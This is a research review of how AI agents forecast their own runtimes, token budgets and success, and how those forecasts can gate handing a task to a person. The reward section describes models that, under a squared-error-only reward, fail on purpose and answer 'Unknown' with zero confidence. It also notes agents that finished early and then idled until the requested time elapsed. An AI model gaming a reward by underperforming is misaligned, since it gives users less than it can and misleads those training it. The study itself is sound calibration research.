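For the AgentTime benchmark, published in October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko chose 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research, from 18 existing benchmarks. They asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it. In a separate session, the same agent did the task with no time limit while a timer ran outside its sandbox. Claude Fable 5.1 worked in Anthropic's Claude Code software, and the two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

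| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median runtime | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Typical miss | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

All three agents tended to overestimate how long they would take, the opposite of the planning fallacy in people. The slopes near 1 mean that forecasts rose roughly in proportion to runtimes, so Sol's error is mostly that it overestimates by a fairly constant factor. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, dividing every Sol forecast by three would cut its typical miss from 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely help the other two agents, which overestimate some runtimes and underestimate others.

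Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because an agent's runtime varies when it repeats a task and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured each runtime only once. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 coding tasks four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. If runtimes vary by a similar amount, chance alone would produce a typical miss of only about 1.3, and most of the error would come from the forecasts.

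Agents can be much better at working for a set time than at forecasting how long they need. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told Astra how long to work, its runtime was typically off by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. Sol's runtimes were off by a factor of 1.77 and Fable's by 2.86.

Following such a request takes less foresight than forecasting, because the agent can check a clock and stop, or finish early and wait. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. A user with a deadline may still do better giving Astra a time limit than asking it for a forecast. That wouldn't work as well with Fable, which ran only 1.9 times longer when the researchers asked for 16 times longer.

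### Why other studies found worse forecasts

Earlier results on the same question were much less favorable. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, April 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or a summary. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to underestimate the time, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the real durations.

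Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right on random pairs, where the durations often differed by a factor of two or more. He then selected 11 pairs in which the task labeled as more complex finished sooner. In one pair, writing a type of memory cache was labeled as more complex than solving a logic puzzle, but the cache took 9.4 seconds and the puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly in 2 of the 11 pairs, or 18%.

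Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged duration by how complex a task looked. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The other three models got 5 or 6 of the 11 pairs right, about what guessing would produce. If all four models had been guessing, there would have been about a 12% chance that at least one would get two or fewer right. Where the durations differ by less than a second, a model could estimate its own speed fairly accurately and still get the pair wrong.

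Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found poor forecasts in an earlier study, in which agents rebuilt programs for the ProgramBench benchmark. Each agent had to state its forecast in the first line of its output and then do the work.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Mean runtime | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
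| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both agents forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 appears well calibrated only because its runs happened to take about that long. Its forecasts for runs that took less than 25 minutes were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

The range of tasks probably explains much of the difference between these flat forecasts and AgentTime's slopes near 1. A forecaster that knows only that exam questions take a minute or two and that rebuilding a program takes an hour will have a steep slope across AgentTime's mixed tasks, but a slope near zero on ProgramBench, where every task is to rebuild a program. Knowing only the kind of task can also raise a forecaster's pooled AUROC. Calculating AgentTime's slope separately within each of its 18 benchmarks would show how much the agents know beyond the kind of task.

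The models also differ, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and AgentTime's main results come from some of the strongest agents of late 2026. Garikaparthi's tasks were also extremely short, and an early study of Fable 5 and Sol found that forecasts were more accurate on longer tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and Sol a program's documentation, or let them try the program before forecasting, but neither made their forecasts consistently more accurate. With the extra information, Sol predicted longer times, even though it tended to stop after about 30 minutes on almost any program.

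### Whose time the agent forecasts

One possible reason for the overestimates is that models learn about durations mainly from text about people. A model may have read many accounts of how long programmers take to write a parser but few of how long a model takes. If it used the human durations to forecast its own, its forecasts would be far too high.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whose time the question asked about in about 4,100 fresh sessions with Fable 5 and Sol. Fable's forecasts for a skilled human professional were about four times longer than those for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Changing "complete" to "finish" in the question moved the forecasts by only about 10%, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the difference. In the most extreme example, rebuilding the LuaJIT programming tool, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person,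 which is about two years of full-time work.

The models expected to be no faster than people on short tasks and roughly ten times faster on long ones. On OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop applications, both expected a person to be faster. The models therefore don't simply repeat human durations, but they could be starting from a human duration and shortening it too little, which would explain why the overestimates are worst on short tasks. The experiment doesn't show how they make their estimates.

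### Estimating a run that is already over

An agent that could sense its own running time should be able to say afterward how long a task took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished runs had taken, while gradually removing information about time. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the agents were almost exactly right. Without the tool, they stayed close when they could still see timestamps and other time cues, and Sol's typical miss was 1.07. When the researchers removed those cues from the transcript, Sol's typical miss rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6.

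Agents without a clock usually judge time better than Sol's 5.38 suggests. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from ten exam questions. Without those, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The researchers had removed hidden reasoning along with the time cues. Exam questions involve few visible actions, so without the reasoning the models probably had very little from which to judge the time.

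The cues were ordinary text, such as the dates on files or a line showing that a test finished in 2.34 seconds, so anyone with the transcript could use them. An earlier study examined 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex. In Claude Code, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with the runtime at 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own reports after the run. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. An outsider who only counted events would have ranked the runs by length about as well as the agents did, though the agents may have noticed something that the count misses.

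Garikaparthi found large errors of the same kind when models had no timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that had taken 8 seconds. In a small test with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

### Forecasts of tokens and budgets

Agents also use up tokens, which determine most of what a run costs. Here their forecasts tend to be too low.

For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the repository and then forecast how many tokens the repair would use. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens. All eight models tended to underestimate their token use, especially for input. The forecast itself used more than twice as many tokens as the repair for two older Sonnet models, but less than 6% as many for GPT-5.2. Human experts' estimates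 of how long a repair would take a developer weren't a good substitute, since their rank correlation with the agents' token use was only 0.32.

Input tokens are easy to underestimate because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose a run starts with 5,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 per step and takes 20 steps. The model processes 43,000 input tokens at the last step, but 480,000 over the whole run. A forecaster that considers only the length of the finished transcript would underestimate the input tokens by a factor of about 11.

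Rereading old context adds many tokens but usually little time, which may partly explain why the same kind of agent can underestimate tokens and overestimate time. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) recorded GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench Verified that took a median of 129 seconds. The median run used about 250,000 to 310,000 tokens, depending on the software around the model, and input made up 99% of the tokens.

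Repeated input can't be the whole explanation, because Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, counted only new tokens and still found forecasts that were too low. They recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, question answering with a search engine, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse where the agent uses money, time and storage space. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model gave a range for the budget it still needed or declared the task impossible.

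In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the predicted ranges were too low more often than too high. On the successful SWE-bench runs, they contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at predicting this figure. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges contained the true figure more often.

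In runs that eventually failed, the models also still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared success impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues' study and AgentTime tested different kinds of forecast, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model forecasting the rest of a run may count only the steps left in its plan and omit those that future mistakes will add, as people do when they take the inside view. A model forecasting minutes also has to estimate its own speed, and if it underestimates that speed, its forecast could be too long despite the missing steps. Asking the same agent to forecast both tokens and minutes at several points in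 a run would help separate these effects.

### What an outside evaluator needs

An outsider can get the agent's speed from a log. Garikaparthi gives the example of a 200-token answer that takes 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through a commercial service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Nothing in the prompt indicates which of these the model is running on. An outsider who has timed earlier runs can use a simple formula:

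runtime ≈ tokens written ÷ tokens per second + time spent waiting for tools

If an agent writes 24,000 tokens at 80 per second and waits three minutes for tests, the run will take about eight minutes. If the provider's speed falls to 40 tokens per second, the same task will take about 13 minutes. An outside evaluator still has to forecast the number of tokens, and past runs can help with that too.

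Neither AgentTime nor *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* compares the agents' forecasts with a forecast based on past runtimes. But the ProgramBench results suggest that even a crude forecast of that kind could be more accurate than the agent's own when the tasks are alike. GPT-5.5's runs took between 5 and 38 minutes and averaged 17.5. An outsider who knew that average from earlier runs and always forecast 17.5 minutes would have been off by at most a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.5's own mean forecast was about four times its mean runtime.

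Lin and colleagues tested a similarly simple baseline for budgets during a run, which assumes that the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. An agent that has spent $3,000 in the first 3 of 12 turns would need another $9,000. In the warehouse simulation, the agents' forecasts were mostly better than this baseline for storage space but often no better for money. The baseline had the advantage that every run lasted exactly 12 turns, which an outsider wouldn't normally know.

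Ouyang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, though for tokens instead of minutes. They collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks from four benchmarks, and compared three forecasters. One always forecast the median of the model's past runs on that benchmark. Another was the agent itself, which could inspect the files before forecasting. TokenCast, the third, is a statistical predictor trained on past runs that uses the task's wording and, once a run is under way, details such as the size of the latest request and the number of steps without progress. These are the average errors on SWE-bench Verified for four of the models, in thousands of tokens:

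| | Past median, before the run | Agent, before | TokenCast, before | Past median, during the run | Agent, during | TokenCast, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 179 | 152 | 144 | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 139 | 151 | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 193 | 164 | 158 | 151 | 132 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 232 | 195 | 213 | 177 | 158 | 106 |

The agents' forecasts before the run were more accurate than the past median in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by about a fifth on average. They therefore reflected information about individual tasks that a simple log of past totals lacks. The agents were roughly even with TokenCast, with the smaller error in 13 of the 24 combinations. This is a good result for the agents, because TokenCast had learned from past runs and the agents' forecasts had not been recalibrated on them. Recalibration might have made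 the agents more accurate than TokenCast.

During the run, TokenCast had the smaller error in all 24 combinations. The agents also had a record of the run so far, but on SWE-bench Verified their forecasts of the remaining tokens were only slightly better than the past median. They apparently made poor use of cues that a statistical predictor could learn to weigh correctly from enough completed runs. TokenCast's ranges were also more reliable. On a set of repeated tasks, the ranges forecast before the run were supposed to contain 90% of the outcomes, but TokenCast's contained 82% and the agents' contained 53%.

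TokenCast's lead depends on a record of similar tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, its error during a run was 1.47 times the agent's. Training it on ten tasks of that kind cut its error to 0.91 times the agent's, and training it on twenty cut it to 0.85 times.

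## Whether training and a record of past results improve self-forecasts

TokenCast needed only ten examples of an unfamiliar kind of task to forecast token use better than the agents did. Agents can also learn from past results, either by seeing them in the prompt or by being trained on them. In the experiments so far, results in the prompt have mostly made models more cautious, while training has also improved how well their forecasts rank tasks.

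### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested how past results in the prompt affect self-forecasts by having models act as freelance programmers. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, for short Python tasks. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, was told whether the code had passed, and gained or lost $1. If it declined, its profit stayed the same and it was not told whether it would have succeeded. All earlier contracts, code and results stayed in its context.

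To make exactly half the contracts solvable, the experiment drew on 271 tasks that every model in the study had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can come in 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and the experiment used each sequence once, for 512 trials. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

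At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but from about the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end than at the start, although their AUROC rose only slightly. In several smaller models, AUROC fell.

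### Why caution paid

Accepting fewer contracts raises profits only if the model declines a larger share of the tasks it can't do than of the tasks it can, so it must already have some ability to tell them apart. A model that declined half of the contracts at random would still fail half of the ones it accepted. A model that can tell the tasks apart but accepts nearly all of them gets no benefit from that ability.

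Suppose a model forecasts a 95% chance of success for seven in ten of the solvable tasks and three in ten of the unsolvable ones, and 80% for the rest. Its mean forecast is 87.5% and its AUROC is 0.70.

| Rule | Contracts accepted | Success rate on those | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the forecast is above 50% | 100% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Accept if the forecast is above 90% | 50% | 70% | $0.20 |

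Profit rises from zero to 20 cents while the forecasts stay the same. Something similar happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose AUROC didn't improve. Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to the lower acceptance rate.

They also found that in nearly all their decisions, the models accepted contracts when their forecast was above a certain threshold and declined them when it was below. The threshold was higher than the break-even point of 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. But a model that had just failed several tasks it rated at 80% might have stopped believing its own 80% forecasts. The researchers inferred the models' attitudes to risk by assuming that the models believed their stated forecasts, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

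An outsider could have made the same improvement by tracking how often the model's 95% and 80% forecasts came true, and would soon have learned to accept only the 95% ones. The chosen tasks were also ones that either all the models had solved or all had failed, so no model could benefit from knowledge that only it had.

The experiment may overstate the effect of a bare list of results, because the prompt told the models that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident. The experiment was also short. Four successes in eight contracts are compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 84%, so even a careful forecaster might not have moved its forecast all the way to 50%. Hidden reasoning might have helped the models learn more from their failures, but they had to decide without it.

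### A reward for accurate forecasts

Developers can go further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the reward does not discourage the model from expressing certainty in both.

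An obvious remedy is to reward accurate forecasts with the Brier score. Let c be the forecast and y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward is the squared error with a minus sign:

−(c − y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward is

−p(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is either 0 or 1, so certain failure scores as well as certain success, and any uncertainty lowers the score. A model with an even chance of solving a problem can expect −0.25 if it tries, but it gets 0 if it writes nonsense and forecasts 0%.

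Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the ordinary reward for success:

y − (c − y)²

The expected value of y is p, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The subtracted term is 0 only when c = p, so a model still gets its highest expected score by reporting its true chance of success. That expected score is p², which rises with p. Even a model with a 10% chance of success has an expected score of 0.01 if it tries, compared with 0 if it fails on purpose.

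If the squared error counts double, an honest model's expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5.

| True chance of success | Squared error only | Success minus squared error | Success minus twice the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

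Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small models with all three rewards. With squared error only, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With double weight, the results varied. On questions about a set of documents with some missing, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after ordinary training. The model gave up more often where its chances were poor, as the formula predicts, and some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It stopped solving anything on one set of math problems, but its accuracy barely changed on another. So a bad incentive doesn't always produce bad behavior, at least within one training run. With the single weight that Damani and colleagues use, accuracy stayed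 close to that of ordinary training.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar questions with missing documents. After ordinary training, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. With the new reward, the calibration error fell to 0.03 and the AUROC rose to 0.69, with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and still 0.21 with the new reward.

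Agents that use tools may need a further change to the reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that confidence can collapse during training when successful and failed runs earn overlapping rewards. Under the formula above, a run with a 5% forecast of success earns about 0.10 if it succeeds and about 0 if it fails, so the two rewards are close on hard tasks. The paper proposes keeping a fixed gap between the rewards for successful and failed runs.

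### Training an agent on whole runs

An agent makes many decisions before it learns whether it has succeeded. Hathidara therefore had the agent state its confidence at every step and scored each statement against the run's final result. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in two text games, TextWorld and the household game ALFWorld, and in WebShop, a simulated online store.

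The first round of training used recorded runs. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with a regression that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. All figures are AUROCs over all steps.

| | Before training | After training | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

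Training made a nearly useless forecast informative, but in two of the three environments an outsider could have done better by counting steps and words. The agent had still learned something else. After Hathidara removed the part of its confidence that these two cues could explain, AUROC was 0.626 in ALFWorld, 0.677 in TextWorld and 0.811 in WebShop, while the untrained agent's fell to about 0.5 in all three. (The WebShop figures rest on only about 20 steps from successful runs.)

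Before training, token entropy was another good cue for an outsider with access to the agent's token probabilities. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and low entropy predicted success with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806. It was a better predictor than the trained agent's confidence in ALFWorld and not far behind it elsewhere. Training weakened this cue. The agent became much more certain of its next token in general, and in TextWorld and WebShop the AUROCs for predicting success from low entropy fell to 0.399 and 0.430, which means low entropy became a sign of failure. An outsider monitoring entropy would have had to reassess how it related to success after the update.

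The form of the reward mattered little in these tests. On WebShop, six different rewards for confidence gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, even though one of them doesn't give the highest expected reward for honest confidence reports. Training with no reward for confidence gave 0.559.

### Learning which tasks are hard

Hathidara also trained the agent on ALFWorld while it played, using four variants of the reward. Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 5% of steps that belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast at the actual rate would have had a Brier score of roughly 0.044 to 0.054, and the trained agents' scores covered the same range.

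The first three steps are more informative because step number barely predicts success there. Pooled AUROC over those steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, but only to 0.708 in a control agent rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format, whatever number it gave.

Nearly all of this gain came from separating hard tasks from easy ones better. Between-task AUROC, which ignores differences between attempts at the same task, rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task, was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, and none of the improvements was significant. Each within-task comparison used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both a success and a failure before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gain.

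After training, the agent also recognized hard tasks sooner. In a test on 64 tasks with randomness turned off, the untrained agent's first forecast was always exactly 50%. The trained versions' first forecasts, made before they had seen the result of any action, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But these early forecasts didn't lead to a better choice of tasks. If a user had run only the half of the tasks with the highest early forecasts, about 36% would have succeeded with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained versions.

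On TextWorld, forecasts showed some sign of improving within tasks, with AUROC over the first three steps rising by 0.07. But the trained agent also stated a readable confidence on more steps, and a control experiment couldn't separate the effect of that from better forecasting. The pooled AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld rose by 0.03, which could be due to chance. Nobody has published a similar test on agents nearly as strong as today's best. Those agents might learn more from their results, or they might already forecast better and have less to gain.

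### What trained models track

A model that has learned to forecast its own accuracy could have learned to examine its state, or it could have learned which topics it does badly on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer separated these possibilities in their ten models by comparing each forecast with two measurements. The first was accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct option. The second was consistency, which shows how far the model concentrates its probability on any one option:

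consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and log M when every option is equally likely. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the three other options, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated forecasts had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. But the researchers took the later forecasts from a trained probe instead of the models' statements, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

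On arithmetic problems close to the training problems, one 9-billion-parameter model's forecasts correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical questions from unfamiliar specialties, the forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never forecast below 25% on the medical questions, the score it would get by guessing among the four options, even though it almost always got many of them wrong by choosing the same wrong answer each time.

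Consistency began to influence forecasts early in training, and actual accuracy did so only later. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition, because it depends on the model's own state. They call the use of accuracy "third-person", because the model learns how well it does on a topic from its results, much as an observer would.

Hathidara's agents seem to have learned mostly third-person knowledge, since they got better at recognizing hard tasks in an environment they had trained in. An outsider who saw the same results would probably learn this too.

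The first-person kind could be more useful for agents than for multiple-choice questions. An outsider can measure an agent's consistency by running it several times, but each run may take hours and be expensive, whereas a self-forecast takes one query. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer didn't test this. Their models answered in a single step, without reasoning, and the training left the adapted copies unable to answer questions.

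### The same results, given to an outsider

Damani and colleagues made a comparison that comes close to giving an agent and an outsider the same training. Their outsider was a classifier, a separate model that reads a question and a full solution and gives the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on the graded solutions of the model that had received ordinary training. These are the AUROCs:

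| | Trained self-forecast | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on factual questions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Trained on factual questions, tested on other kinds | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Trained and tested on math | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Trained on math, tested on other kinds | 0.60 | 0.55 |

On familiar questions, the self-forecast was much worse than the classifier in math and slightly better in the other subject. A short warm-up on 500 written examples of how to analyze uncertainty raised its math score to 0.78, equal to the classifier's. On unfamiliar questions, the self-forecast did better than the classifier after both kinds of training, which is the best evidence here that an agent can learn more from its own results than an outsider can.

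But the self-forecasting model had the advantage of writing an analysis of its uncertainty before it gave a number, which an outside model could also do. The classifier gave its number directly. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on factual questions to skip the analysis, its Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.21 to 0.26, close to the classifier's 0.27. The two forecasters also judged different solutions, because each training method produced its own model. And the classifier was a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, so the comparison can't show how an evaluator from another company would have done.

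When the record contains only questions and results, an outside evaluator seems to forecast an agent's success almost as well as the agent does. Xiao and colleagues trained two models on each other's histories and found that self-forecasts were better by an average of only about 0.013 AUROC.

The value of an agent's record of past results depends on what else the outside evaluator can see. Mammen and colleagues trained several predictors on the same runs and results. The probe that read the agent's activations at each action had an AUROC 0.064 higher, on average, than the best predictor limited to token probabilities. Most customers of a commercial agent cannot fit such a probe or train the agent, but they can paste its past results into the prompt or fit their own predictor to what they can observe.

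The forecaster in Hathidara's experiment with recorded runs was, in a sense, an outside evaluator. The original agent produced all the runs, including the test runs, but the forecasts came from a copy whose weights had changed during training. The copy learned to predict the outcomes of a slightly different model's runs from a record of that model's steps.

The forecaster does not have to be a copy of the agent. Researchers could train a model from another family on the same recorded steps and outcomes, then compare its forecasts with the copy's on new runs. The new model should be of similar ability, so that it doesn't forecast better just by knowing more about the task. It would be especially informative to score how well each forecaster distinguishes successful from failed attempts at the same task. An outsider can learn from a shared record which tasks are hard, so any remaining advantage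 for the agent is more likely to appear in these within-task scores.

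## Whether an agent's own forecast should decide when it hands over

Even a mediocre forecast can be useful if it improves decisions about which tasks to leave to the agent. The forecast is usually used as a gate, meaning that software lets the agent act if the forecast meets a threshold and otherwise passes the task to a person or a stronger model. The agent's own forecast is the most convenient one to use, but convenience alone doesn't make it suitable for this purpose.

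### The break-even probability

Suppose that handing over a task costs 2, mostly for the time of the person who takes it on, and that an error by the agent costs 10. If the agent succeeds with probability p, letting it act has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p). That is less than 2 only when p is above 0.8. In general:

act if p > 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error)

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when forecasts are accurate. The rule assumes that the person always succeeds. If the person succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected cost of handing over is 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, and the threshold falls to 0.7.

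Overconfidence has the same effect as setting the threshold too low. An agent that overstates every probability by 0.2 will pass a threshold of 0.8 whenever its real chance of success is above 0.6. An agent that always forecasts 0.85 but succeeds 35% of the time never hands anything over. It costs 6.5 per task, while handing over every task would cost 2, so the user would be better off without the agent.

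### What recalibration can save

Recalibration would lower this agent's forecast from 0.85 to 0.35. The agent would then hand over every task, and the cost would fall from 6.5 to 2. But the user could get the same result by not using the agent. Bringing the cost below 2 takes discrimination, because the forecasts have to identify a group of tasks on which the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time.

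The table shows four hypothetical agents that each succeed on 35 of 100 tasks. Before recalibration, every agent forecasts a success probability above 0.8 for every task, so each costs 6.5 per task.

| Forecasts after recalibration | AUROC | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 35% for every task | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 50% for 40 tasks, 25% for 60 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 90% for 30 tasks, 11% for 70 | 0.86 | 1.7 |
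| 100% for 35 tasks, 0% for 65 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

An AUROC of 0.63 is about the best that the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study achieved when forecasting before a run. Forecasts of this quality don't help at this threshold, because even the tasks they rate as more promising succeed only half the time. If handing over cost 6 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.4, and the same forecasts would save an average of 0.4 per task compared with handing over everything.

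In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested several methods on 10,705 answers from a model with 2 billion parameters, nearly all to questions about a given passage. The model's stated confidence was well calibrated, with an error of only 0.07, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was close to 0.5). A gate that used this confidence with a threshold of 0.5 let through almost every answer, and 82% of those were right, compared with 80% of all answers.

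A probe on the model's activations had a much worse calibration error of 0.22, but an AUROC of about 0.88. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers. Outside predictors that read only the text had AUROCs of about 0.80. A much larger model's stated confidence might be more informative.

### Handing over during a run

Once a run is under way, the agent can also continue for a while and decide later. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which each further step costs something but brings new evidence. If the only choice were between finishing the task and handing it over now, the comparison would be:

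finish: cost of the remaining steps + (1 − p) × cost of an error

hand over: cost of handing over + (1 − q) × cost of an error

Here q is the helper's chance of success. This comparison can make an agent hand over too early. Suppose the costs are again 2 and 10, the helper always succeeds, and the agent has a 60% chance of having fixed a bug. Submitting the fix has an expected cost of 4, so handing over at a cost of 2 looks better. But if the agent can run a test that costs 0.3 and shows for certain whether the fix works, it can hand over only when the test fails, which lowers the expected cost to 0.3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. Running the test first is better than handing over immediately whenever the fix has more than a 15% chance of working, whereas submitting it untested is better only above 80%.

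To find the best policy, one works backward from the last step, where the agent can only submit or hand over. At each earlier step, one compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost after it. Shaikh proves that the best policy has a threshold at every step, though the threshold can rise or fall during the run.

In a 40-step simulation where 60% of tasks would succeed, the simple comparison set the first threshold at 83% and handed over 68% of the tasks. The best policy kept its threshold between 2% and 8% until the end, then raised it to 75%. It handed over 40% of the tasks, and 96.0% of the final answers were right, versus 93.4% with the simple comparison. Waiting helped this much because each step used few resources and was informative. An agent that is about to delete records should hand over before that step, because later evidence can't undo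 the deletion.

Shaikh also tested handing over midway on 257 short Python tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the agent and a 7-billion-parameter model as the helper. The forecast came from a regression on the agent's token probabilities, not from a statement by the agent. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 early in the answer to 0.76 at the end. To get 75% of the tasks right, handing over midway took 30% fewer tokens than letting the agent finish every answer first. (This counts a token from the larger model as no more expensive than one from the smaller, so the saving in money could be quite different. The test also used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how much the best policy would gain.)

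Confident mistakes do the most damage when an agent's own forecast decides whether it hands over a task. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help.

### Leaving the decision to the model

So far, software has applied the threshold. Many agents instead have a tool for asking for help and decide for themselves when to use it, which requires them to weigh their chances of success against the downsides.

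DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted trend, the model would hand over more than half of its cases even at perfect accuracy. The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong, but a user who switched models would get a very different policy without being told.

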